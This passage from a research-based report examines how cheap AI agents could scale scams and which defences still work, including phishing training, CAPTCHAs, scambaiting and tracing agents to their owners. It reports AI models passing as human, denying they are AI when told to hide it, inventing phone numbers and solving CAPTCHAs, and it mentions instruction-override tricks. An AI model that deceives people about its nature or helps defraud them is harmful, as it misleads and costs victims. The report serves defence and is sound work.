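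This limit is weaker for scams than for the account break-ins Herley was writing about, because a scam victim sends the money willingly and may not complain for weeks, which gives the scammer more time. Some victims also pay in cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse. Recruiting mules is itself a form of social engineering. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that criminals recruit many unwitting mules through job offers or romance scams. An agent that can persuade somebody to invest can presumably persuade somebody to accept a payment, although no agent does so in the documented operations.

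**Victims' money and attention** are limited, however much the attacker spends. A person can lose the same savings only once, though victims often attract further scams, including offers to recover what they lost. People also have limited time to answer strangers, so if everyone receives ten friendly messages a day from them, each message becomes less likely to get a reply.

When AI agents handle the replies, a scammer's attention is no longer scarce, so wasting it does less damage. Herley's 2016 paper proposes hurting scammers with phantom targets, which look promising but never pay. A thousand fake replies waste $20,000 if each costs the scammer $20 to handle, but only $200 if agents cut that to 20 cents. The paper on scambaiting, which means leading scammers on to waste their time or learn about them, predicts an arms race in which scammers use agents to screen out fake victims and defenders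 keep making the fakes more lifelike.

### The case for large growth

The strongest reason to expect more attacks is that lower costs make more people worth approaching. If each failed approach costs 20 cents instead of $20, a group in which only 1 person in 5,000 would pay $2,000 becomes profitable to target. Small sums become worth stealing too. To break even, a scam that takes $70 needs about 1 buyer in 15 to pay if each conversation costs $5, but only 1 in 700 if it costs 10 cents. Squire notes that labour costs have traditionally held back scams worth only a few dollars. Running both sides of the simulated furniture sales cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

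Scammers who have AI tools already target a wide range of people. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that the people in Koorimannil's records came from at least 17 countries and included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a widowed tailor in Kurdistan and a security guard in Poland. A targeted attacker of the kind Herley described in 2010 would have ignored most of them. Translation software and a captive worker were enough to make them worth messaging, and an agent would lower the cost further.

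Growth could also come from new criminals. A scam compound needs a building, guards, recruiters and protection from the authorities, which only an organised group can arrange. Somebody with a rented graphics card and a few hundred accounts needs none of these. There also seems to be room for more scammers, since reported scam losses in the United States reached a record $15.9 billion, according to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026).

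### The case for saturation

Spam is the closest precedent for an attack that costs almost nothing per person, and it made surprisingly little money because sending more messages didn't increase the number of people who wanted to buy. Herley's 2016 paper cites research that put the yearly revenue of all the world's spammers at tens of millions of dollars. One network of infected computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

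This precedent is limited because the research covered spam that advertised products and couldn't hold a conversation. A spammer earned a few dollars from a sale, while a romance scammer can take somebody's life savings. The research does show that reaching many people cheaply doesn't guarantee large takings, but it provides little evidence of how much a persuasive agent could extract from each person who replies.

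Competition among scammers is a more general reason to expect saturation. In the summary of a talk, Herley argues that independent attackers compete for the same victims and so reduce one another's returns. In the earlier table, one gang with cheap agents made $1,842,000 from its million people. If ten similar gangs approach the same people and divide the victims equally, each makes about $69,000. With fifteen gangs, each makes about $3,000, and with sixteen, they would all lose money.

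At that point, the gangs together take the same $1.97 million from the same 985 people as the first gang did alone, and they spend nearly all of it on reaching people. The average person receives almost ten approaches instead of fewer than one. Scam messages can therefore increase many times over while losses barely change, so a count of messages would greatly exaggerate the growth in harm.

This example assumes that a fixed 1,000 people are viable targets and that each pays only once. Both could be wrong in either direction. Repeated approaches may teach people to ignore strangers, which would shrink the pool. But they may also catch more people at a bad moment, such as after a bereavement, or with a story that happens to fit their lives. Better agents could also persuade people whom no human scammer would have had time to convince.

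Saturation will probably also reach some populations sooner than others. Many groups already target English-speaking retirees, so additional gangs would mostly compete for the same savings. Speakers of smaller languages, and people with only a few hundred dollars to lose, have been targeted less because they weren't worth a worker's time. Cheap agents could add the most new victims among these people, although there is less to steal from each one.

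On this evidence, a large increase in attempts is much more likely than an equally large increase in losses. Losses should still grow, because cheap conversation lets scammers reach profitable targets they used to miss, and because they can still get mules and accounts, though these are expensive. Scammers may not keep much of what they save on wages, though. If many gangs can buy conversation for cents, they will bid against one another for accounts, phone numbers and mules, and suppliers will be able to charge more. Herley thought that specialists who sell services to other criminals already captured much of the money in online crime.

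## Defences that rely on the target noticing

If AI agents make it profitable to approach more people, more people will have to protect themselves. They are usually advised to learn the signs of a scam, but many of those signs appear because scammers write in a second language, handle dozens of chats at once or send everyone the same email, and AI agents have few of these weaknesses.

### Clues in the messages

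**Language errors and generic greetings** are still reasons to suspect an email, but their absence no longer suggests that it is genuine. Attackers are now unlikely to write badly or to find it too expensive to write to each person separately. Czybik and colleagues' system personalised emails for three cents each, and Gressel and colleagues report that scam workers use ChatGPT to write in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian at a native level.

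In a chat, typos can make a scammer more convincing. Gressel's agent added them on purpose, and people trying to tell humans from AI sometimes cite a typo as evidence that the other party is human. A wrong personal detail is a better clue, as it was for the students in Milan.

**Inconsistency over a long conversation** can expose a human worker who confuses one victim with another, or a team that passes a chat from one person to the next. An agent that rereads its notes every morning can more easily stay consistent. Participants forgave occasional slips by Gressel's agent, perhaps because people also forget things.

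Slow or scripted replies suggest that a busy scam worker is pasting from a playbook. A model can reply at any speed the attacker chooses. It can also write a new reply every time, so searching the web for a suspicious phrase is less likely to find other victims who received it.

Timing is still a useful clue on live calls, because software can be too slow. When Barrington and colleagues asked people how they had recognised a video avatar, 6.6% of answers mentioned delays and 18.0% mentioned unnatural movement. Better software will probably remove these clues as well.

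### Telling a person from a machine

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and has to decide which is the human. Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 such games with 284 students and online workers for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Judges talked to both partners at once for up to five minutes. Another 205 people took part in a 15-minute version.

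Some of the models were told to play a shy young person who used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. If judges could not tell the machine from the person, they would choose the machine half the time.

| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | Not tested | 59% |
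| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | Not tested |

Judges did worse than chance against GPT-4.5 with a persona. Tripling the time didn't make them reliable, although GPT-5's lead over the humans was only marginally significant. The persona made a large difference, and a scammer's agent would normally have one.

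The most common ways of testing a partner weren't the most effective. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions or experiences in 50%. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models have learned from so much writing about them. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

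Neither knowing a lot about AI nor frequently using chatbots consistently helped. Students did somewhat better than online workers, possibly because they could ask fellow students about campus life. That advantage may not last against an agent that researches its target first.

Human judges have done better in other tests. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million people held two-minute chats and then guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 68% of the time overall and 60% when the partner was a bot. In the paper's own test, 17 people in group chats with AI models sometimes mistook a model for a person.

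Speech is harder to fake than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested AI systems in spoken conversation, and none passed as human. Participants who knew AI best were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least. Experience may help more with voices than with text because people learn to recognise unnatural sounds more easily than unnatural wording.

All of these people knew they might be talking to a machine, and Jones and Bergen's judges knew that exactly one of their two partners was. Scam victims get no such warning, and neither did the participants in Gressel's experiment, only one of whom detected the agent unaided.

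People can also recognise a machine without recognising a fraud. Many of those who gave confidential information to ViKing, the automated phone caller, said they had realised it was an AI. Trusting someone because they are human is just as dangerous, because the workers in scam compounds are all human.

### Asking for proof

Someone who is unsure whether they are talking to an AI can ask directly, but most people don't. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, 784 people from 49 countries read or heard part of a conversation and gave the reply they would use to find out. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about whether the other side was an AI. Another 18% were questions about the other side's life or background, and 11% were requests to do something, such as join a video call. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because they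 could offend a real match.

The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models that had been given a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instruction to hide what they were. Individual models admitted to being an AI in 8% to 92% of their answers. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. Models also admitted it less often in scam scenarios than in customer service. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) similarly found that models that readily say they are AI can do so much less often when they have a professional identity to maintain.

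A fraudster can lower these rates further by telling the model, in one sentence, to hide that it is AI. When the researchers gave this instruction to six of the most forthcoming text and speech models, the models admitted to being AI in only 3% to 27% of answers. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from almost 90% with no role or instructions to below 5%. Asking is still worthwhile because a "yes" is informative, but a "no" is little reassurance, and a human scammer would also truthfully say no.

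Asking for a photo or phone number works as a defence only if a fake identity is expensive or difficult to produce. Insiders in Gressel's study reported paying $70 to $100 for the identity documents used to set up a profile, and several of the models in Squire's furniture experiment made up a phone number.

A video call is a stronger test because automated avatars are still easy to spot, so the attacker usually needs a person, but scam compounds already have people who can take the call. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders whom Gressel's team asked about AI described routine use of fake faces or voices, including face swaps for short "verification" calls. Some operations used a stand-in instead. A successful call shows only that somebody was available for a few minutes, and that person may be dishonest or may not have written the messages.

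People also cannot rely on a voice or face seeming right, since listeners in the earlier tests often accepted cloned voices as real. Repeated excuses for avoiding a call are still a good reason for suspicion, but a call that does take place should not count as permission to send money.

### What phishing training achieves

Companies try to teach staff to notice fraud by sending fake phishing emails and showing a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one test email a month, drawn from a set of ten.

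The researchers randomly divided staff into five groups. After a click, four groups saw different kinds of training, either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, with either general tips or tips about the email they had just received. The fifth group saw only an error message. Across the ten emails, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, or about 17 fewer clicks per thousand emails.

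The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it nearly a year before.

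The training probably had a small effect partly because few people read it. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking a phishing link later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The trial covered one organisation and used a training company's stock emails. It counted clicks, so it can't show whether training stopped people from entering their passwords. Training might work better or worse against an email an agent wrote for one person.

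Other large studies also suggest that such training has little benefit. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training people after they clicked on a phishing email could make them more likely to fall for later ones. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), by some of the same researchers, found a small benefit from training. But Ho and colleagues note that emails warning staff about the consequences of failing another test worked just as well. People may benefit mainly from being reminded that phishing exists. The 2024 study also found that training could leave employees overconfident.

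Looking for clues may even be the wrong thing to teach. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 test campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email were more likely to click on the next, mostly because some people are always more prone to clicking. Training pages that pointed out the clues in the email made this repeat clicking slightly worse, while pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or used emotion or simple rules of thumb, largely removed it. But each campaign had its own email and page, so other differences between campaigns could explain part of this result.

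Evidence on training for AI-written attacks is much more limited. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) reports a pilot in which people who took a customised, game-like course did better than those who took a commercial one. All participants came from an academic setting, and the researchers describe the result as preliminary evidence of better awareness. The pilot doesn't show whether the benefit would last for months in a busy workplace, or whether the training would help someone an agent had befriended over a week.

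#### Reporting as a reason to keep training

Supporters of training can argue that clicks are the wrong measure, because a single quick report can let a security team remove an email from every inbox. Training could therefore be worthwhile even if it barely reduced clicks. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports led to quick detection of new campaigns, that the workload was acceptable and that employees kept reporting over long periods.

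Reporting works best when many people receive the same message. In Hydari's data, staff reported 5.6% of the test emails. At that rate, if 100 people received the same email and each decided independently whether to report it, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. If an agent writes a different email to each person, a report about one may not help the security team find the others. Francia and colleagues' survey suggested that people may also report tailored emails less often.

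It is also unclear how much training increases reporting. Ho and colleagues didn't measure it, and Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of reporting the next email by only about 0.8 percentage points. A simple reporting button and quick feedback might increase reporting more than another course would.

Handling reports of suspected phishing is becoming faster. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts who used a Microsoft AI agent to sort reported emails identified up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as those who didn't. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. None of this helps someone who meets a scammer on a dating app and has no security team to tell.

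### Laws that require AI to identify itself

Governments can also require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, so that people don't have to work it out themselves. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required this since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026).

A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed much of the rest of the Act. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, most of the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or later, while Article 50 is largely unchanged. The consultancy EY notes one exception in Article 50, which gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start labelling the content they generate. The trade publication Net Influencer reports that the duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes had no grace period.

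A law requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI works on companies that regulators can find and fine, such as a bank with an automated helpline. It won't deter a romance scammer, who is already committing a serious crime under a false name, often from another continent. It also doesn't stop the scammer's software from posing as a person, since one instruction is usually enough to make a model hide that it is an AI.

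The rule may be more useful against businesses that operate openly but deceive their customers. The studio behind the 4,700 AI dating personas needed advertising and payment processors, which would have given regulators a place to start investigating. It aimed its apps at Americans, but a similar business with European users would now have to disclose its chatbots.

Disclosure could also help scammers. If people get used to honest companies labelling their AI, they may assume that anyone without a label is human.

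### Judging the request

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. It is more practical to focus less on who the stranger seems to be and more on what they want, because some requests are dangerous whether the sender is a person or a machine, and however friendly or fluent they are.

| Request | Why it is a warning whoever makes it |
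|---|---|
| Pay a familiar bill into a new account | The invoice can be genuine while the account belongs to a thief |
| Read out a security code | The code may let the caller log in or approve a transfer |
| Pay a fee before receiving a job, a delivery or your own money | The other side can take the fee and disappear |
| Invest through a site that an online acquaintance recommends | Whoever runs the site can display any profit they like |

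The last of these is easy to underestimate because a fake investment site can look professional and even pay out. One of Gressel's interviewees had heard that a copy of such a site, including the source code, cost a little over $200. The scammers invent fees and freeze accounts later, so a successful small withdrawal doesn't prove that the rest of the money is safe.

Honest suppliers sometimes change banks, so Marta can't refuse every new account number, but she can stop and check each one before paying. She would need to do this for suppliers she trusts as well as for strangers. The phishing trials measured clicks, so they don't show how reliably people would keep to such a rule. It would be hardest to follow after two weeks of friendly emails, when checking might feel like an insult to Daniel.

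## Defences that rely on attackers being few, slow or easy to find

Marta has help in guarding against Daniel. Her email provider filters messages, websites limit what a new account can do, and the police arrest fraudsters. Most of these controls date from a time when every scam conversation needed a person to run it. They work by slowing that person down or finding them.

| Control | What it assumes | What agents change | What it can rest on instead |
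|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that group messages | Scammers reuse their wording | Every message can be different | Links, domains and bank accounts, which scammers still reuse |
| Blocklists and sender reputation | Scammers keep an address long enough to get a bad record | Software can spread messages over many addresses | The time and money needed to build a good record |
| Rate limits | Each attacker has few accounts | One operator can run hundreds | The price of phone numbers and identity checks |
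| CAPTCHAs | Software can't solve the puzzles | Models solve most of them | How the visitor solves the puzzle, for now |
| Language barriers | Scammers can't write the language | Models write many languages fluently | Local phone numbers and bank accounts |
| Queues of reports | Reports arrive no faster than staff can read them | Attacks can multiply without more criminals | Grouping reports that share an account |
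| Raids | Scams need many workers in one place | A few people can run the software from anywhere | Owners, suppliers and money launderers |
| Scambaiting | A scammer's time is valuable | A conversation costs cents | The accounts scammers reveal in order to get paid |

### Filters and blocklists

An email provider that receives the same message ten thousand times can block every copy once it recognises one, but filters that look for exact copies are easy to evade. *EPhishCADE* (2025) describes a method that groups phishing websites by the digital fingerprints of their files, and notes that changing a single character in a file is enough to evade it.

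Looser filters look for similar wording, but a model can write a new text for every message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how similar the wording was when five models used a person's social media posts to write several emails to them. On a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (exactly the same words), the averages were between 0.20 and 0.23.

Scammers already vary their wording, whether or not they use AI. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile scam messages collected from Reddit, found that more than 95% were similar in meaning but not in sentence structure. A filter could group messages by meaning, but it might also catch genuine ones, such as a courier's notice of a missed delivery. AI may make scams harder to distinguish from genuine messages, since *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that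 AI-written phishing emails resembled legitimate ones more closely than older phishing emails did.

It is better to group messages by something the attacker has to pay for. *Web Phishing Net (WPN)* (2025) groups similar web addresses and domains, which can expose a whole campaign at once, however the emails are worded. Daniel's emails contain no link, but if forty personas like him tell forty bookkeepers to pay into the same bank account, the frauds can be linked through that account.

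Blocklists record addresses that have sent scams, and reputation systems give less trust to senders with a bad record or none. Both work best when a scammer keeps using the same address. In the email project that Siadati and colleagues studied, 1,170 of the known scam addresses never replied, and about half of those were already inactive, so blocking them would protect nobody. But email providers may have closed some of the inactive accounts, in which case the scammers had to replace them.

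### The price of an account

A rate limit caps what one account can do, for example by letting it message only 20 strangers a day. An operator with 500 accounts can still send 10,000 messages a day without exceeding the limit on any of them. Software can easily keep 500 personas apart, which a human worker would struggle to do. The protection a rate limit gives therefore depends on how much it costs to get more accounts.

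Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and suppliers sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of the prices. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the UK. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". At those average prices, verifying 500 accounts would cost about $2,500 with Japanese numbers and $50 with British ones.

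The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID requirements. Platforms can also raise the effective price by rejecting virtual numbers, which they can often recognise. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from whether the supplier used virtual numbers or physical SIM cards, which require a phone farm.

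National laws can cut off part of the supply of account verifications. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, suppliers stopped selling Russian verifications by September 2025 but kept selling those of other countries. A scammer who doesn't care where an Instagram account is registered can still buy one from another country. National rules should help more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where the target can see the country code. The index measures prices, not fraud, so it doesn't show how many scams a higher price prevents.

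### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as picking out every photo of a bus, that websites use to keep software out. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of the puzzles and every AI agent did far worse. Less than a year later, *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reported an open model that solved 84.2% of its puzzles, up from 39.3% before training. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) compares its own system with an earlier one that cost only $2.40 per hundred solutions.

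Changing the puzzles now stops a solver only briefly. Salman and Bicakci combined a fast image recogniser with a slower general model and used the slower model's answers to train the fast one. They then simulated a year in which a website altered its images every month to fool the recogniser, and the system recovered each time.

Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle works better than checking the answer alone. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models on puzzles that also recorded clicks and drags. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 88.0% of the time, but passed only 23.8% of the time when its actions were checked as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate with both checks, at 45.0%.

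Even a 45% pass rate may be enough for an attacker. If a website allows three tries and each has the same independent chance of success, the agent gets through 83% of the time. Newer models will probably do better, as would a model trained on this particular check. Song and colleagues used their own rules for judging clicks and drags, so commercial systems could be harder or easier to pass.

### Less widely spoken languages

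A scam gang used to need a Hungarian speaker to defraud people in Hungary. Gangs still pay for language skills. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that workers looking for jobs in the industry post CVs listing the languages they speak and the countries they have targeted. But translation software has removed most of the language barrier for text, as the range of countries in Koorimannil's records suggests.

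Speakers of smaller languages keep some protection because scammers who write fluently still need a local phone number or bank account. A scammer who can write perfect Japanese, for example, still has to pay Japanese prices for a WhatsApp account with a Japanese number. This protection is weak where numbers are cheap and strangers can easily open bank accounts.

### Queues of reports

Moderators and fraud analysts usually check suspicious accounts one at a time. If a team can clear 1,000 reports a day and 1,100 arrive, the backlog reaches 3,000 after a month and each new report waits three days. Koorimannil had four days to win over each victim, so with that backlog a scam could be nearly over before anyone checked it.

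Reports are already arriving in very large numbers. The FBI's internet crime centre received more than a million complaints in 2025 for the first time, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at NIST, which analyses newly reported software flaws. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed 45% more of them in 2025 than in any earlier year, but its backlog kept growing, and NIST now handles the riskiest first.

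Defenders can't keep up for long by hiring more analysts when attacks cost cents each. Software can help sort reports of attacks, and analysts can save more time by grouping them. If 200 personas collect money through ten bank accounts, an analyst who groups reports by account has ten cases instead of 200.

### Raids, sanctions and arrests

Cambodia has carried out one of the largest crackdowns on scam compounds. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), from the state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse, reports that the authorities shut 737 scam centres and deported 21,100 foreigners between July 2025 and June 2026. In August 2026, the government claimed that no compounds remained (ABC News, *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds*, 2026).

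Many operators seem to have moved instead, some within Cambodia and others, Le reports, to countries including Vietnam, Sri Lanka and Nigeria. In one case, Vietnamese police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese person over romance scams run from a rented hotel with equipment and data brought from Cambodia. The group had avoided hiring locals or targeting Vietnamese victims so it wouldn't attract attention. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, told Le that starting a 15-person operation would cost less than $4,000, because sellers on Telegram supply scripts, stolen data and money laundering.

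The crackdown also reached workers more than owners. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to work on Cambodia for the US aid agency, told Le that the authorities had avoided acting against the vast majority of the bosses. Of 20,926 suspects detained in the first half of 2026, 2,637 (13%) went to court, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodian Authorities Clamp Down on Online Scams* (2026). That share is hard to interpret because many detainees may have been trafficking victims, whom the courts should not punish.

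It is unclear how much the raids have reduced fraud. Singapore's police recorded 14.4% fewer scam cases in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Singapore scam, cybercrime cases fall 17.9 pct in H1* (2026). The raids may have contributed, but so may Singapore's own measures.

Agents would make raids less effective because there would be fewer people to find. If software replaced the 87% of staff who handled conversations in the Myanmar division that Gressel's team mapped, about 40 people would remain, and they wouldn't all need to work in one building. After a raid, anyone who escaped arrest could restart the software elsewhere without recruiting or training new staff to handle conversations.

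Some of the remaining staff are easy to find. Le found an advertisement for a "model" to work nights in Pakistan for $4,000 to $5,000 a month. It fits the usual pattern of adverts for people to appear on romance scammers' video calls. A month of that person's work costs as much as setting up Hieu's whole 15-person operation. Police can follow such adverts and the sellers on Telegram.

Sanctions depend less on how many people a scam operation employs. The United States has issued 146 sanctions over scams linked to Cambodia, according to Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026). An owner who replaces workers with agents still wants to spend the money, so freezing assets hurts just as much. But investigators first have to identify the owner, which may be harder without workers who can describe that person.

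### Wasting a scammer's time

Scambaiters, who pose as victims to keep scammers talking, have long used software such as "Lenny", a chatbot that stalls phone scammers with recorded audio clips. The original aim was to keep scammers too busy for real victims, but an AI agent can talk to scambaiters and real victims at the same time.

Scambaiting can still reveal the bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets that scammers use to get paid. The company behind the system that Siadati and colleagues studied passed such details to banks and the authorities. If an account number leads a bank to a money mule, the scammer has to replace that mule's account, whether a person or an agent wrote the messages.

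*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, published in November 2026, examines what happens when both sides use agents. Siadati, who co-wrote it, works for Cybera, a company in this field, so he has an interest in the answer. The paper models each conversation as a game of up to 25 turns. The scammer builds trust, introduces the story, asks for payment and then discloses an account. A conversation can also break down in suspicion or end early.

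The scammer doesn't know whether the other side is a victim or a baiter. Each turn produces a green signal (typical of a victim), a yellow one (ambiguous) or a red one (suspicious), and the scammer updates its estimate using Bayes' rule:

new chance of a victim = V × p / (V × p + B × (1 − p))

Here p is the previous estimate, and V and B are the chances that a victim and a baiter would produce that signal. Suppose 30% of contacts are baiters, and a red signal appears in 20% of victims' turns and 35% of baiters' turns. One red signal lowers the estimated chance that a contact is a victim from 70% to 57%, and a second lowers it to 43%.

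| Event | Scammer's points | Baiter's points |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn with a baiter | −5 | +3 |
| Each turn with a victim | 0 | None |
| A victim pays | +100 | None |
| The scammer gives up | −20 | 0 |
| A baiter obtains account details | Loses the account | +150 |

Scammers risk dropping real victims if they are too suspicious and exposing a mule account if they are too trusting. The baiter can't see how suspicious the scammer is, only the stage of the conversation and the scammer's last move. It has to choose between pressing for account details, which looks suspicious, and playing along, which may never get them. Pressing worked in 22.9% of conversations with baiters and playing along in 9.9%, but the advantage almost disappeared once scammers became moderately better at spotting baiters.

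In the simulations, scamming became unprofitable when 55% to 60% of contacts were baiters. Defenders would therefore need scammers to contact 1.2 to 1.5 million convincing fakes for every million real people. The threshold depends on the invented payoffs, including the assumption that scammers lose nothing by talking to a real victim. The number of accounts revealed peaked when baiters made up about 45% of contacts, because scammers facing more baiters gave up sooner.

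Cutting the scammers' cost per turn to an eighth helped the baiters gather information. Scammers stopped giving up early, and the share of baiters who obtained a mule account rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. Scammers earned more per conversation but ran out of mule accounts sooner. Their average earnings multiplied by the number of conversations came to about 22,000 points in both cases.

With the same number of baiters among eight times as many contacts, scammers held almost four times as many conversations before running out of accounts and earned about seven times as much in total. Agents make it easy to contact more people, so defenders would also need more baiters.

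In all 16 simulated campaigns, the scammers ran out of mule accounts before the defenders ran out of email identities. This is largely because the scammers started with 50 accounts and the defenders with 1,000 identities. Neither side could get replacements in the simulation, whereas real gangs recruit new mules.

The paper also concludes that defenders win when both sides improve at the same pace, but its "equal-pace" comparison gives defenders a head start. The baiters' skill at imitating victims is always 0.15 to 0.25 higher than the scammers' skill at detecting them, each on its own scale from 0 to 1. The comparison therefore doesn't establish who would win if both sides also started level.

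The model provides good support for using scambaiting to gather intelligence, but weak support for using it to bankrupt scammers. The intelligence is useful only if banks act on it quickly, but they must check it first, because a scammer who suspects a trap could supply an innocent person's account number.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Tracing the bank account used in a scam leads to a mule, who may know nothing about the people running it. Chocron and colleagues, who include the leader of the week-long texting experiment, propose tracing the agent instead. The victim sees only the persona, while the company hosting the model can see which customer is using it but not whom the agent is talking to. The proposed method links the persona to the customer.

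An authorised investigator, such as a police unit, takes over the victim's side of the conversation and includes a distinctive signal in a message. The agent passes the message to its model, so the signal ends up in the records of the company hosting the model. The investigator then asks the company to search for the signal in records from a narrow period around the time of the message. A unique reference code is enough if the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, but a cautious owner could have software reword every message before it reaches the model.

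When owners hide, the researchers use signals that survive rewording, such as a writing habit. Many people share any one habit, so the investigator secretly picks a combination from a longer list. In the main test with conversations, investigators used five habits from a list of 30, and the company looked for at least three of those five.

| Conversations the company correctly identified | Share |
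|---|---|
| Messages reach the model unchanged | 96.4% |
| The owner's software rewords every message | 83.1% |
| The owner knows the list and removes any habit on it | 19.2% |

The search also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations. If a company had 10,000 conversations active at the time, the search would return about 150 false matches alongside the right one. The investigator could repeat the process with a new combination and keep only the customers who matched both times. About two false matches would remain if the errors were independent, but they might not be, since somebody with unusual writing habits could match twice.

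In a test with nine of these habits, removing them roughly doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers, which a scammer's agent needs to reply sensibly. The company still identified 84.7% of those conversations. An owner could instead drop every conversation that contains enough of the habits, but with a stricter search that would mean abandoning 84% of ordinary conversations, including most of those with real victims.

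A small model wrote all the test conversations, which covered everyday requests for help. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real scammer or on a real company's records. It also requires companies to keep records and answer investigators' requests quickly, with safeguards against misuse by investigators.

An owner can avoid the search by running an open-weight model on private hardware. The search would still work on open-weight models that scammers use through a hosting company, if the company cooperates. Resellers are another obstacle. The studio behind the dating apps bought most of its access to Claude through resellers, so a search would have led first to a reseller's account, and investigators would then have needed the reseller to name its customer.

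## Defences that do not depend on who is attacking

Tracing an agent to its owner helps only after somebody has recognised the fraud. Other controls act on the login or the payment itself, so they work the same way whether the attacker is one man or one of ten thousand AI personas. Many of these controls fail because someone is allowed to make exceptions and an attacker can talk that person into making one.

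### Logins with no secret to give away

A user knows their password and can read a code sent by text message, so a persuasive caller or a fake page can get either out of them. A passkey replaces both with a pair of very large numbers, called keys, that the user never sees.

1. During set-up, the user's device creates the two keys. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public one.
2. At each login, the website sends the device a new random number.
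3. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the web address it is connected to. The user approves the login with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, which stays on the device.
4. The device uses the private key to sign the random number together with the address. The website checks this signature with the public key.

Suppose Marta follows a link to a perfect copy of her email provider's login page. The page's address differs from the real one, even if only by a letter, so her browser finds no passkey for it. The attacker could pass on the random number that the real site sends for signing, but a signature made on the fake page would contain the fake address, and the real site would reject it. Marta can't read out the private key over the phone either, because she doesn't know it.

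Singapore added passkeys to Singpass, its national digital identity service, in July 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Phishing losses had already fallen from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026, so passkeys can't explain that drop. They also can't help with most scams, because victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the cases reported in that half-year, and a secure login doesn't stop someone from sending their savings to a fake investment site.

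The gaps are in the other ways into an account. Many websites keep a password as a fallback, and an attacker can ask the user for it. Websites also need a way to let people back in when they lose their phones. If they do this by emailing a link, an attacker who gets into the user's email can get into the account too.

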